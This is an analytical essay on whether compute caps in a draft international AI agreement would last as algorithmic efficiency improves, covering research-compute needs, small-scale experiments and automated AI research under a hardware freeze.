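Suppose a new method doubles training efficiency at 10^24 FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^26 FLOP, it makes training eight times as efficient. Analysts who had measured it only at 10^26 FLOP would think that a legal run of 10^24 FLOP was now equivalent to 8 × 10^24 FLOP with the old method, when the correct figure is 2 × 10^24.

Scale-dependence also means that past growth in compute has inflated estimates of g. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018, then trained larger models until 2025 without inventing anything else. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold over that range of sizes, a comparison with LSTMs would show efficiency improving by almost 40% a year. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of increasingly large models improves by 63% a year when compared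 with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. Under a cap, the largest training runs would stop growing, so this apparent progress would stop too.

The table shows how long the cap in the earlier example would last at each estimated rate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth a year | Years until a 10^26 capability needs only 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, runs of 10^16 FLOP | Mainly model design and training methods | 1.35-fold | 15 |
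| Patel and Han, runs up to 10^19 FLOP | Model design and public data | 1.57-fold | 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs of each year | Mainly model design and training methods | 2.1-fold | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | About threefold | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including data and post-training | Tenfold | 2 |

The 15-year figure is probably too optimistic for this cap. It comes from runs of 10^16 FLOP, and a legal run could be a hundred million times larger. Developers working at 10^24 FLOP already get a very large benefit from the Transformer. None of these experiments comes close to that size, so it remains unclear how much new methods would add there.

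Patel and Han suspect that small models also benefit most from careful data selection, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before its revision without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if algorithmic gains depend on scale. A capped developer could keep improving its data and post-training, and the estimates of slower progress leave out most of that work. Treaty drafters would be prudent to plan for a cap that lasts a few years, though it might last longer.

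### Lowering the cap over time

To keep pace with algorithms that become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and 1.2 × 10^22 after four.

The limit on unregistered hardware has to fall too. The 16 H100s that the draft exempts would need two years to complete a forbidden training run today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same chips could match that run's results in 81 days after two years, and in nine days after four. Scher and colleagues calculate that the minimum size of cluster that inspectors monitor must fall by two-thirds every year to keep the original level of protection.

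Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years. A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has roughly a fifth of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and the limit would reach that level after about four years. It would take closer to three years if consumer hardware also improved by 30% a year, the trend in computing power per dollar that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites. These times are very sensitive to g. The limit would reach one H100 in 14 months at tenfold growth a year, and in about nine years at 1.35-fold growth a year.

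A falling cap would also ban more ordinary research over time. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year and the cap fell to match, the ban's threshold would reach 10^22 FLOP in 4.2 years, the level below which the draft now requires no report. In under seven years, the ban would cover the billion-parameter test models for which the Olmo team designed its benchmarks.

The coalition would also have to choose a rate of reduction without knowing g, and its errors would compound. If it lowered the cap threefold a year while efficiency rose tenfold, a legal run after three years would have 37 times the intended effective compute. If efficiency rose only 1.35-fold a year, the cap would be 11 times stricter than necessary by then.

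Sudden advances are even harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of average progress. Epoch AI reports an estimate that the first reasoning models later brought a roughly tenfold gain on some mathematics and science tests. The coalition can't build steps of that size into a schedule of annual reductions, and it might have little warning of them.

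Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. With threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, a falling compute threshold would reach those computers within a few years. Keeping the agreement workable for decades, as they intend, would require slowing that growth.

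## Limiting the compute available for experiments

Better algorithms come from research, and most AI research needs chips. Nobody can predict from theory how much a new layer design or learning rule will help a language model, so researchers train models with and without it and compare the results. Inspectors can't see an idea, but limiting the compute for these tests might still slow its discovery.

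Experiments already take up most of developers' spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The final training runs accounted for about 10% of spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Zhipu AI and 23% at MiniMax. The rest, roughly $4.5 billion at OpenAI, paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, because chips often sit idle between short runs.

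### One idea from small test to final run

In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a single signal that passes through the whole network. In 2024 researchers proposed hyper-connections, which split this signal into several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them, and early results were good.

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek's researchers then tried the idea in a larger model, with 27 billion parameters. The loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 training steps because the learned mixing had amplified the signal up to 3,000-fold through the layers. The model still beat the ordinary design on standard tests, but a fault like this could ruin a larger and more expensive run. The researchers fixed it by forcing each mixing step to take weighted averages of the streams, which held the amplification to about 1.6-fold. In tests at three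 sizes, the new version's advantage shrank only slightly as the models grew. DeepSeek later used it in V4-Pro, which activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a rough estimate of the compute at each stage. The estimates for the three tests assume the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and count every parameter. They are probably too high because these models also use only some of their parameters for each token.

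| Stage | Model | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Small test | 3 billion parameters | Up to 10^21 |
| Medium test | 9 billion parameters | Up to 10^22 |
| Test that exposed the fault | 27 billion parameters | Up to 9 × 10^22 |
| Final run | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | About 10^25 |

A researcher with a budget of 10^21 FLOP could have tried hyper-connections but might never have seen the fault. Other methods go through similar checks. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) confirmed the benefits of Muon, a newer optimiser, in a model with 3 billion active parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. That one run took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek also used Muon for V4-Pro, which took about 180 times as much compute.

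### The compute behind 36 innovations

The main evidence on how much compute research needs comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, went through the technical reports on Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their direct predecessors and listed 36 pretraining innovations the developers had used. For each one, Barnett found the paper that introduced it and estimated the total FLOP used to train the models for that paper. Where the paper named the chips, Barnett also recorded their combined speed.

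The Transformer is one of the entries that required less compute. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine with eight old chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, required the most compute of any entry, at 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP.

Half of the 36 innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Eight of those nine are faster ways to do the same mathematics. Their inventors knew that the model would learn exactly as before, so they only had to run a few steps and measure the speed. Hardware figures exist for 23 innovations, and the work for 13 of these would have fitted on eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress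 dramatically.

The compute requirements are rising, however. Among projects that used more than negligible FLOP, the operations used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar improved much more slowly, so cheaper chips explain little of this growth. If both trends continue, the median project in 2028 will use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress.

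But the trends show what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. In Barnett's data, projects with more hardware also performed more operations. A laboratory that gets a bigger cluster tends to run bigger experiments, whether or not smaller experiments would have answered the question.

### FLOP caps and hardware caps on research

A FLOP cap on research would set a budget for total compute over a period, such as Barnett's example of 10^21 FLOP a month. Governments could enforce it through central cloud providers or through counters built into the chips. The cap is stricter than it looks next to the limits in the MIRI draft, because those apply to single training runs, and a laboratory could divide its work into any number of small runs.

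A hardware cap stops different projects than a FLOP budget does. A FLOP budget would barely have affected the nine innovations that used negligible operations, yet one of them needed the equivalent of 485 H100s for a short time. A cap of 16 H100s, the draft's limit for unregistered clusters, would have blocked that project and seven others out of the 23 with known hardware. All eight are techniques for spreading training over many chips or fitting large models into their memory. They would be of little use to a developer who obeyed the cap, but would help someone secretly training a model across many sites.

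Under a hardware cap, researchers can partly make up for having fewer chips by running experiments for longer. At the Olmo team's efficiency, eight H100s perform 10^21 operations in under four days and about 10^23 in a year. A year of computation would cover the reported FLOP of 29 of the 36 innovations, although some of those also needed more than eight chips at once.

### What Barnett's count leaves out

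Papers rarely report failed experiments. Barnett therefore treats the totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, and the spending figures from Denain and Wu suggest that the unreported part is large. But the researchers may have needed less compute than the totals, since people with fewer chips would plan more carefully and abandon weak ideas sooner.

Nobody knows how large the undercount is, but its effect is easy to calculate for any assumed size. The table shows how many of the 36 innovations fit within various compute budgets, first using the published totals and then assuming each project used ten times as much.

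| FLOP budget for a whole project | Fit as published | Fit if the true total was ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 18 | 14 |
| 10^22 | 24 | 18 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 24 |
| 10^24 | 36 | 29 |

Even a tenfold undercount would not change the general picture, because so many of the projects were cheap.

The count also misses most validation at scale, which often happens later and in another laboratory. DeepSeek retested two innovations from other developers before adopting them, and Barnett lists these retests as separate entries. Its test of multi-token prediction took 1.74 × 10^23 FLOP. Its test of a method that teaches models to fill gaps in a text took 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP, more than the original paper had used. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work in small experiments but scale poorly. However, a compute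 cap would make some of this validation unnecessary, because if no legal training run can exceed 10^24 FLOP, nobody has to show that a method still works at 10^26 FLOP.

Barnett studied only open models and only pretraining. Closed laboratories have more chips and may depend on larger experiments. The evidence on post-training is mixed. When Barnett wrote, post-training generally took much less compute than pretraining, and *TinyZero* had tested DeepSeek's method very cheaply. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so testing a new method properly may now take more compute too.

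Scarce compute would also change what researchers work on. Barnett expects them to turn to ideas that take little compute to develop and that suit smaller models. Under an agreement, these ideas would weaken the cap most.

### Whether the largest advances need large experiments

Barnett's count gives a minor change to the tokeniser the same weight as the Transformer. If the few most important advances also need the most compute, a cap could allow half of all innovations and still prevent most of the progress.

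*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), used published results to estimate how much training compute various methods save. It credited the Transformer with a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only part of the model, with a 7- to 11-fold gain. It classed both as dependent on scale. Methods that help at every size had much smaller gains, such as 1.7-fold for rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, summarised an earlier version of the work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and put the scale-dependent share of the cumulative gain at perhaps 99%. Josephson concluded that hardware controls would slow the discovery of major breakthroughs but not stop smaller improvements.

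The team also trained small language models at two sizes and measured how quickly each method reached a given loss, relative to a baseline. A value of 2 means the method needed half as many training steps as the baseline, and a value below 1 means it needed more.

| Method | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
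| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two methods improved with size, as the team had predicted, but these tests are weak evidence. The two models are close in size, and the team stopped each run after about a twelfth of the usual training. Counting steps also doesn't capture the purpose of sparse attention, which is to reduce the compute each step needs on long texts, or the main benefit of multi-query attention, which is to speed up the finished model. And the methods that were supposed to help equally at every size lost much of their advantage in the larger model.

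A more basic problem is that researchers can discover a method without a large run, even if it needs one to show its full benefit. A commenter on a copy of Josephson's post pointed out that researchers first demonstrated the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention with only about 10^19 FLOP each. Barnett's figure for the Transformer is similar. In the revised paper, Sanderson and colleagues accept that scale-dependent ideas may first appear in small experiments.

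A cap would have had very different effects on the two scale-dependent innovations that Gundlach's team identified. The Transformer would have fitted under almost any cap. The Chinchilla study, which compared runs of many sizes, took 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP by Barnett's estimate. Under a cap of 10^22 FLOP, its researchers would have had to infer the right balance between model size and data from much smaller models.

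Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research, has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He notes that progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s for a "small" experiment, which may be enough to reveal a scale-dependent gain. If Josephson is right, a cap of 16 H100s would damage research far more than a cap of several hundred.

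### How well small experiments predict large ones

Many researchers distrust results from very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the usual problem is poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate. Small models are unusually sensitive to these settings. Of randomly chosen settings, 7.9% came close to the best result for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings may therefore reject a good idea because the settings were bad.

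Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 settings per size, they found no usable pattern. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could predict the larger models' loss accurately.

Lourie and colleagues then tested whether a Transformer should normalise the signal before or after each layer's main computation. The field had taken almost three years to settle on "before". They reached the same answer with about 1,500 small runs. Together, these used as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion parameters, or about 6 × 10^20 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. Eight H100s could do that in a few days, so this kind of research would still be possible under a very strict cap.

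The method has limits that matter for an agreement. Lourie and colleagues already knew the answer they were looking for. Their predictions worked across about a tenfold range of model sizes, but small errors grew quickly beyond that. Under one reasonable assumption about the lowest possible loss, their data implied that normalising afterwards would eventually work better as models grew.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) reviews other attempts to predict large models' performance from small tests. In one, researchers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from tests that used a thousandth of the compute. Predictions often failed when the training recipe changed along with the size. Some abilities appear only in models above a certain size, so researchers can't measure them in smaller ones. König and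 colleagues stress that only a larger run can confirm whether results from small tests carry over.

Research on training data is even harder to do at small scale. Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that two models with the same loss have similar abilities, but this holds only if both were trained on the same data. Researchers who change the data therefore can't use loss reliably to compare models. A cap on experiments could slow work on data more than work on model design, and better data may account for much of recent progress.

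### What caps at several levels would slow

Neither a budget of 10^24 FLOP per project nor a cap of 1,000 H100s would have stopped any of the innovations in Barnett's list in the form their inventors published. Either limit would mainly affect the leading companies, which run many large experiments at once, and would affect more projects each year if research keeps needing more compute.

Budgets between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would interfere with validation. The larger tests of hyper-connections and Muon fall in or near this range, and the Chinchilla study lies just above it. Researchers would still have plenty of new ideas but would find it harder to tell which ones work in large models, so more of their permitted training runs would fail or disappoint. The MIRI draft would also restrict runs above 10^22 FLOP to approved techniques. Scher and colleagues also want to monitor runs of this size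 to learn how far algorithms have advanced despite the bans.

A cap of 10^21 FLOP or eight H100s would rule out about half of the innovations as their inventors developed them, and most serious work on data. The other half would remain possible, including an invention as important as the Transformer. The cap would also be very difficult to enforce. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

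No one has measured how much the overall pace would fall. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace. The comment under Josephson's post contains a similar guess, that a fivefold cut would roughly halve the pace. By the square-root rule, a hundredfold cut would slow progress tenfold. If efficiency now triples every year, tripling it would take ten years after such a cut, and the hundredfold gain that would defeat the cap in the earlier example would take 42 years instead of 4.2.

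That is probably too optimistic, because the rule is an assumption about ordinary changes in compute and may not hold for such a deep cut. The rule also concerns the total compute used for research, and a cap on each laboratory does not limit the number of laboratories. A thousand groups with 16 H100s each could test many small ideas and share the results. AI systems that plan experiments better than people do could also get more out of each chip. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that if skill cannot substitute for experiments, a shortage of compute would hold back even very capable AI researchers.

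## Automated AI research inside a fixed compute budget

Estimates of how much a compute cap would slow research mostly assume that people do the research. AI systems now do part of it, using the same kind of chips that an agreement would limit. If AI systems become able to do all of it, a company could add millions of AI researchers without buying more chips.

### The loop with the hardware frozen

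Suppose an agreement freezes the number of chips a company has, and the company has an AI system that can do everything its human researchers do. The company runs many copies of the system on some of the chips. The copies come up with new methods, write the code and test it on the remaining chips. Some of these methods reduce the compute needed to run each copy, so the same chips support more copies. Others make training more efficient, so the next system is a better researcher even though training it took no more compute. More efficient training also reduces the compute needed for each experiment, so the company can run more of them. The company then has more copies, and more capable ones, looking for further improvements.

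If each round takes less time than the last, AI progress could accelerate sharply without more hardware, which is called a software-driven intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether this could happen. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

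Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Leading companies employ a few thousand human researchers. The estimate divides the roughly 10^13 tokens the chips can generate in a day by the about 500,000 tokens that models produced in up to eight hours of work on a set of AI research tasks. It assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much compute to run as today's systems.

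The same arithmetic applies to very small clusters. Even if generating those tokens took all of OpenAI's roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, each H100-equivalent would support about 12 AI researchers. A cluster of 16 H100s, which MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered, would then support about 190 researchers, with the same tenfold uncertainty.

Chips that are running automated researchers can't run experiments at the same time, so a company has to divide its fixed compute budget between the two. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That share must have started below 1%, but OpenAI has not disclosed how large it is now.

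### How much research AI does now

Companies still need human researchers, but AI does a fast-growing part of the work. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, whose AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development that these systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

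Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives newer figures from OpenAI. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users.

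Technical workers surveyed by METR gave estimates of how much AI had raised their productivity that ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times. METR also tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Chan and colleagues estimate that this length has recently doubled about every three months, and they extrapolate the trend to projects of several months by mid-2028. METR describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

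None of these figures measures how much faster AI progress has become. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 agent workdays measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not whether the agents could replace three researchers. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning. Productivity surveys depend on people's impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

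AI can do a large share of a project's work and still speed the project up only a little. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. Even if AI did 90% instantly, the remaining 10% would limit the gain to tenfold.

### Returns to research effort

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists summarise this with a number, r, called the returns to research effort. Doubling research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

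Now suppose AI does all the research and doubling software efficiency doubles the effective number of AI researchers. If r is above 1, the doubled workforce more than doubles efficiency, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, the rate of progress stays constant. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress gradually slows.

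Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared it with estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, with 90% intervals that together run from 0.38 to 3.2. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, had also concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns.

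Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate at these values. In their model,

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is software efficiency, c is a constant, λ describes how much additional researchers speed up progress, β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find, and r equals λ/β. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

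There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. Counts of language-model papers leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision. The model also comes from studies of whole economies, in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

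The biggest problem for an agreement is that the estimates use data from years when compute was growing quickly. Part of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments or from methods that work only in large models. Chan and colleagues therefore expect r to be lower when compute is fixed.

Ho and Whitfill offer a simple adjustment for fixed compute. They estimate from OpenAI's spending that compute contributes about two-thirds of effective research effort and people about one-third. If compute can't grow, additional AI researchers increase only the labour part, which divides every estimate of r by three and brings them all below 1.

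The difference greatly affects how long a cap lasts. In the earlier example, developers needed a hundredfold gain in efficiency to reach a dangerous capability within the legal limit. The table uses Chan and colleagues' equation, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months in every case.

| Case | r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
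| Average of the published estimates | 1.39 | 76% | 16 months |
| Constant pace | 1 | 100% | 2.5 years |
| Average divided by three for fixed compute | 0.46 | 146% | 9 years |

Even the nine-year case leaves out the initial jump in research labour when AI takes over research. If automation increased research labour tenfold at once, progress under the same equation would be about 2.9 times as fast from the start, and the hundredfold gain would take about three years. An r below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but there could still be a large burst of progress first.

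Cunningham and colleagues tried to judge whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate without more people or compute. They calculate that this would require AI research to become at least 15% more productive with each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over the same period, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was about 9% a point, below the 15% required.

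By that measure the loop has been too weak so far. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gain from each point has probably been rising. Chan and colleagues also think AI research has not reached the threshold but is getting closer.

### When experiments become the limit

Dividing r by three assumes that a company can always make up for scarce experiments by adding enough researchers. Many people in the field doubt this, because at some point researchers have to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection with a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity function:

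Y = [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour. Each equals 1 today. The number a sets the relative weight of compute, and p describes how easily labour can replace compute. When p is negative, progress needs both, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can add.

Take a = 0.5 and p = −0.2, and keep experiment compute at its present level, so K = 1. Since 1/p is −5, the formula becomes

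Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

With today's labour, the bracket and Y both equal 1. With 100 times as much labour, L^(−0.2) falls to about 0.40, the bracket falls to about 0.70, and progress is about six times as fast. As labour grows without limit, L^(−0.2) approaches zero and the bracket approaches 0.5, so the pace of progress approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32 times today's and cannot exceed that however many AI researchers are added.

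The ceiling is very sensitive to p, as the table shows for a = 0.5.

| p | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |

Estimates of p from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the acceleration at somewhere between about twofold and 100-fold. Epoch AI has used an estimate for American manufacturing, which corresponds to p = −0.4, to argue that compute might stop an explosion early.

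Forethought thinks p is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The estimates from other industries come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Those estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, while AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee at a company were as good as the best one. Forethought presents its work as a rough research note and estimates a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

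The formula also shows how a company would divide its chips. Suppose that half run AI researchers and half run experiments, and that better software then lets each chip run 1,000 times as many researchers. With p = −0.2, experiments are now scarce relative to labour, so the company should move chips until 76% of them run experiments. Progress would then be 12 times as fast as at the start, compared with ten times under the even split. Moving every chip to experiments would only double the compute for them, so reallocation can raise the ceiling on progress from 32 times the starting speed to at most 64 times.

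A freeze on chips would therefore still allow a very large acceleration at this value of p. A cut would slow progress more, because the ceiling on its speed is proportional to K. With a tenth of today's experiment compute, even unlimited AI labour could make progress only 3.2 times as fast as it is now.

### Two answers from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the only direct attempt to estimate how well labour can replace compute in AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they compared research compute per employee with the price of compute relative to wages.

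The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − p) and measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use σ% more of it per employee. When σ is above 1, the two can replace each other fairly easily, and a fixed compute budget puts no ceiling on research output. Each limits what the other can do when σ is below 1.

When they measured compute in FLOP, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which corresponds to a p of about 0.6. On this evidence, a shortage of compute would not stop an intelligence explosion. They then measured compute in near-frontier experiments, dividing a company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers achieve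 nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

The two results differ because, relative to wages, the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a large experiment rose. As FLOP became much cheaper, companies bought so many more that wages took a smaller share of their spending, so they appeared to be replacing labour with compute. But training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of an experiment near the size of the largest run rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if they could not do without these experiments.

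The data can't show which way of counting is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute. If the true ratio changed over time, the result for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

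Forethought objects to counting only large experiments, for much the same reason as Davidson. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run therefore fell sharply, but progress did not slow.

An agreement would change this comparison, because a cap on training runs fixes how large a frontier run can be. At the Olmo team's efficiency, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could complete more than 50 runs of 10^24 FLOP a day. If the MIRI draft's limit applied to training runs but left that fleet available for research, researchers could run many experiments at the full legal size. The pessimistic result from Whitfill and Wu would then offer little reassurance. To make large experiments scarce, an agreement would have to limit chips or total research compute.

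### Research that adapts to the limit

Scale-dependent innovations could hold back AI researchers in another way, because a company whose compute is frozen can't make full use of them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. The usual model makes capability proportional to effective compute, here written A × T, with T for training compute. They replace it with

capability = min(A, T) × T

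With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect. AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but those algorithms wouldn't help until the company had more compute.

Past progress may have depended on scale because researchers expected compute to keep growing, which gave them little reason to look for methods that made the most of a fixed budget. Under a lasting freeze, people and AI systems would probably turn to such methods, as Barnett also expects. Academic researchers with few chips already do this to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid self-improvement might still be possible on fixed compute if research shifted toward these methods.

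No one knows how many such methods remain to be found, and past progress is a poor guide because compute was growing at the time. AI systems might also get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, which would let them learn more from each permitted experiment.

### Data, time and organisations

Other shortages could slow the loop even if compute did not. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text from the internet to grow too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, as R1 did, because a program can check the answers. AI research has the same advantage, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. Biology, by contrast, often requires slow and expensive laboratory work.

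Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI systems could improve very quickly at optimising algorithms and at other tasks with checkable answers, but much more slowly at the rest. This would help an agreement meant to limit abilities that depend on scarce data, but would help less with cyberattacks, since much of that work takes place entirely on computers.

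Some steps also take time that additional researchers can't shorten. The largest training runs, for example, can last three months or more. Companies can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving one model through post-training. Ho and Whitfill add that some discoveries have to come in sequence, so even an unlimited number of excellent researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes. A compute agreement with a low hardware limit would make the waits longer.

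The quality of automated researchers' ideas may be another limit. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but additional spending stopped helping after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each further 1% improvement, and their returns fell much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take all the fruit within reach. The agents' results come from a single run in the first half of a year when models improved quickly, so newer models may do better.

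Organisations can also slow the work down. A new method has to pass through design, coding, testing and integration before it improves a finished model, and OpenAI acknowledges that a failure at any of these stages can hold up the rest. OpenAI's staff still choose research priorities and decide when to train or release a system. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that AI will become far better than people at writing code and finding bugs, but that the larger software systems around that code will remain subject to much the same constraints.

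These limits make an explosion less certain, but a state relying on a compute agreement can't count on them to last, because a company can reorganise and AI systems can take over the remaining tasks. A shortage of chips lasts as long as governments enforce it.

### What a freeze on chips leaves open

A freeze on chips slows progress only while r at fixed compute stays low, and governments don't have the data to estimate it. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on spending to run AI systems. Without that data, the members of an agreement could not tell whether the freeze was giving them nine years or 16 months.

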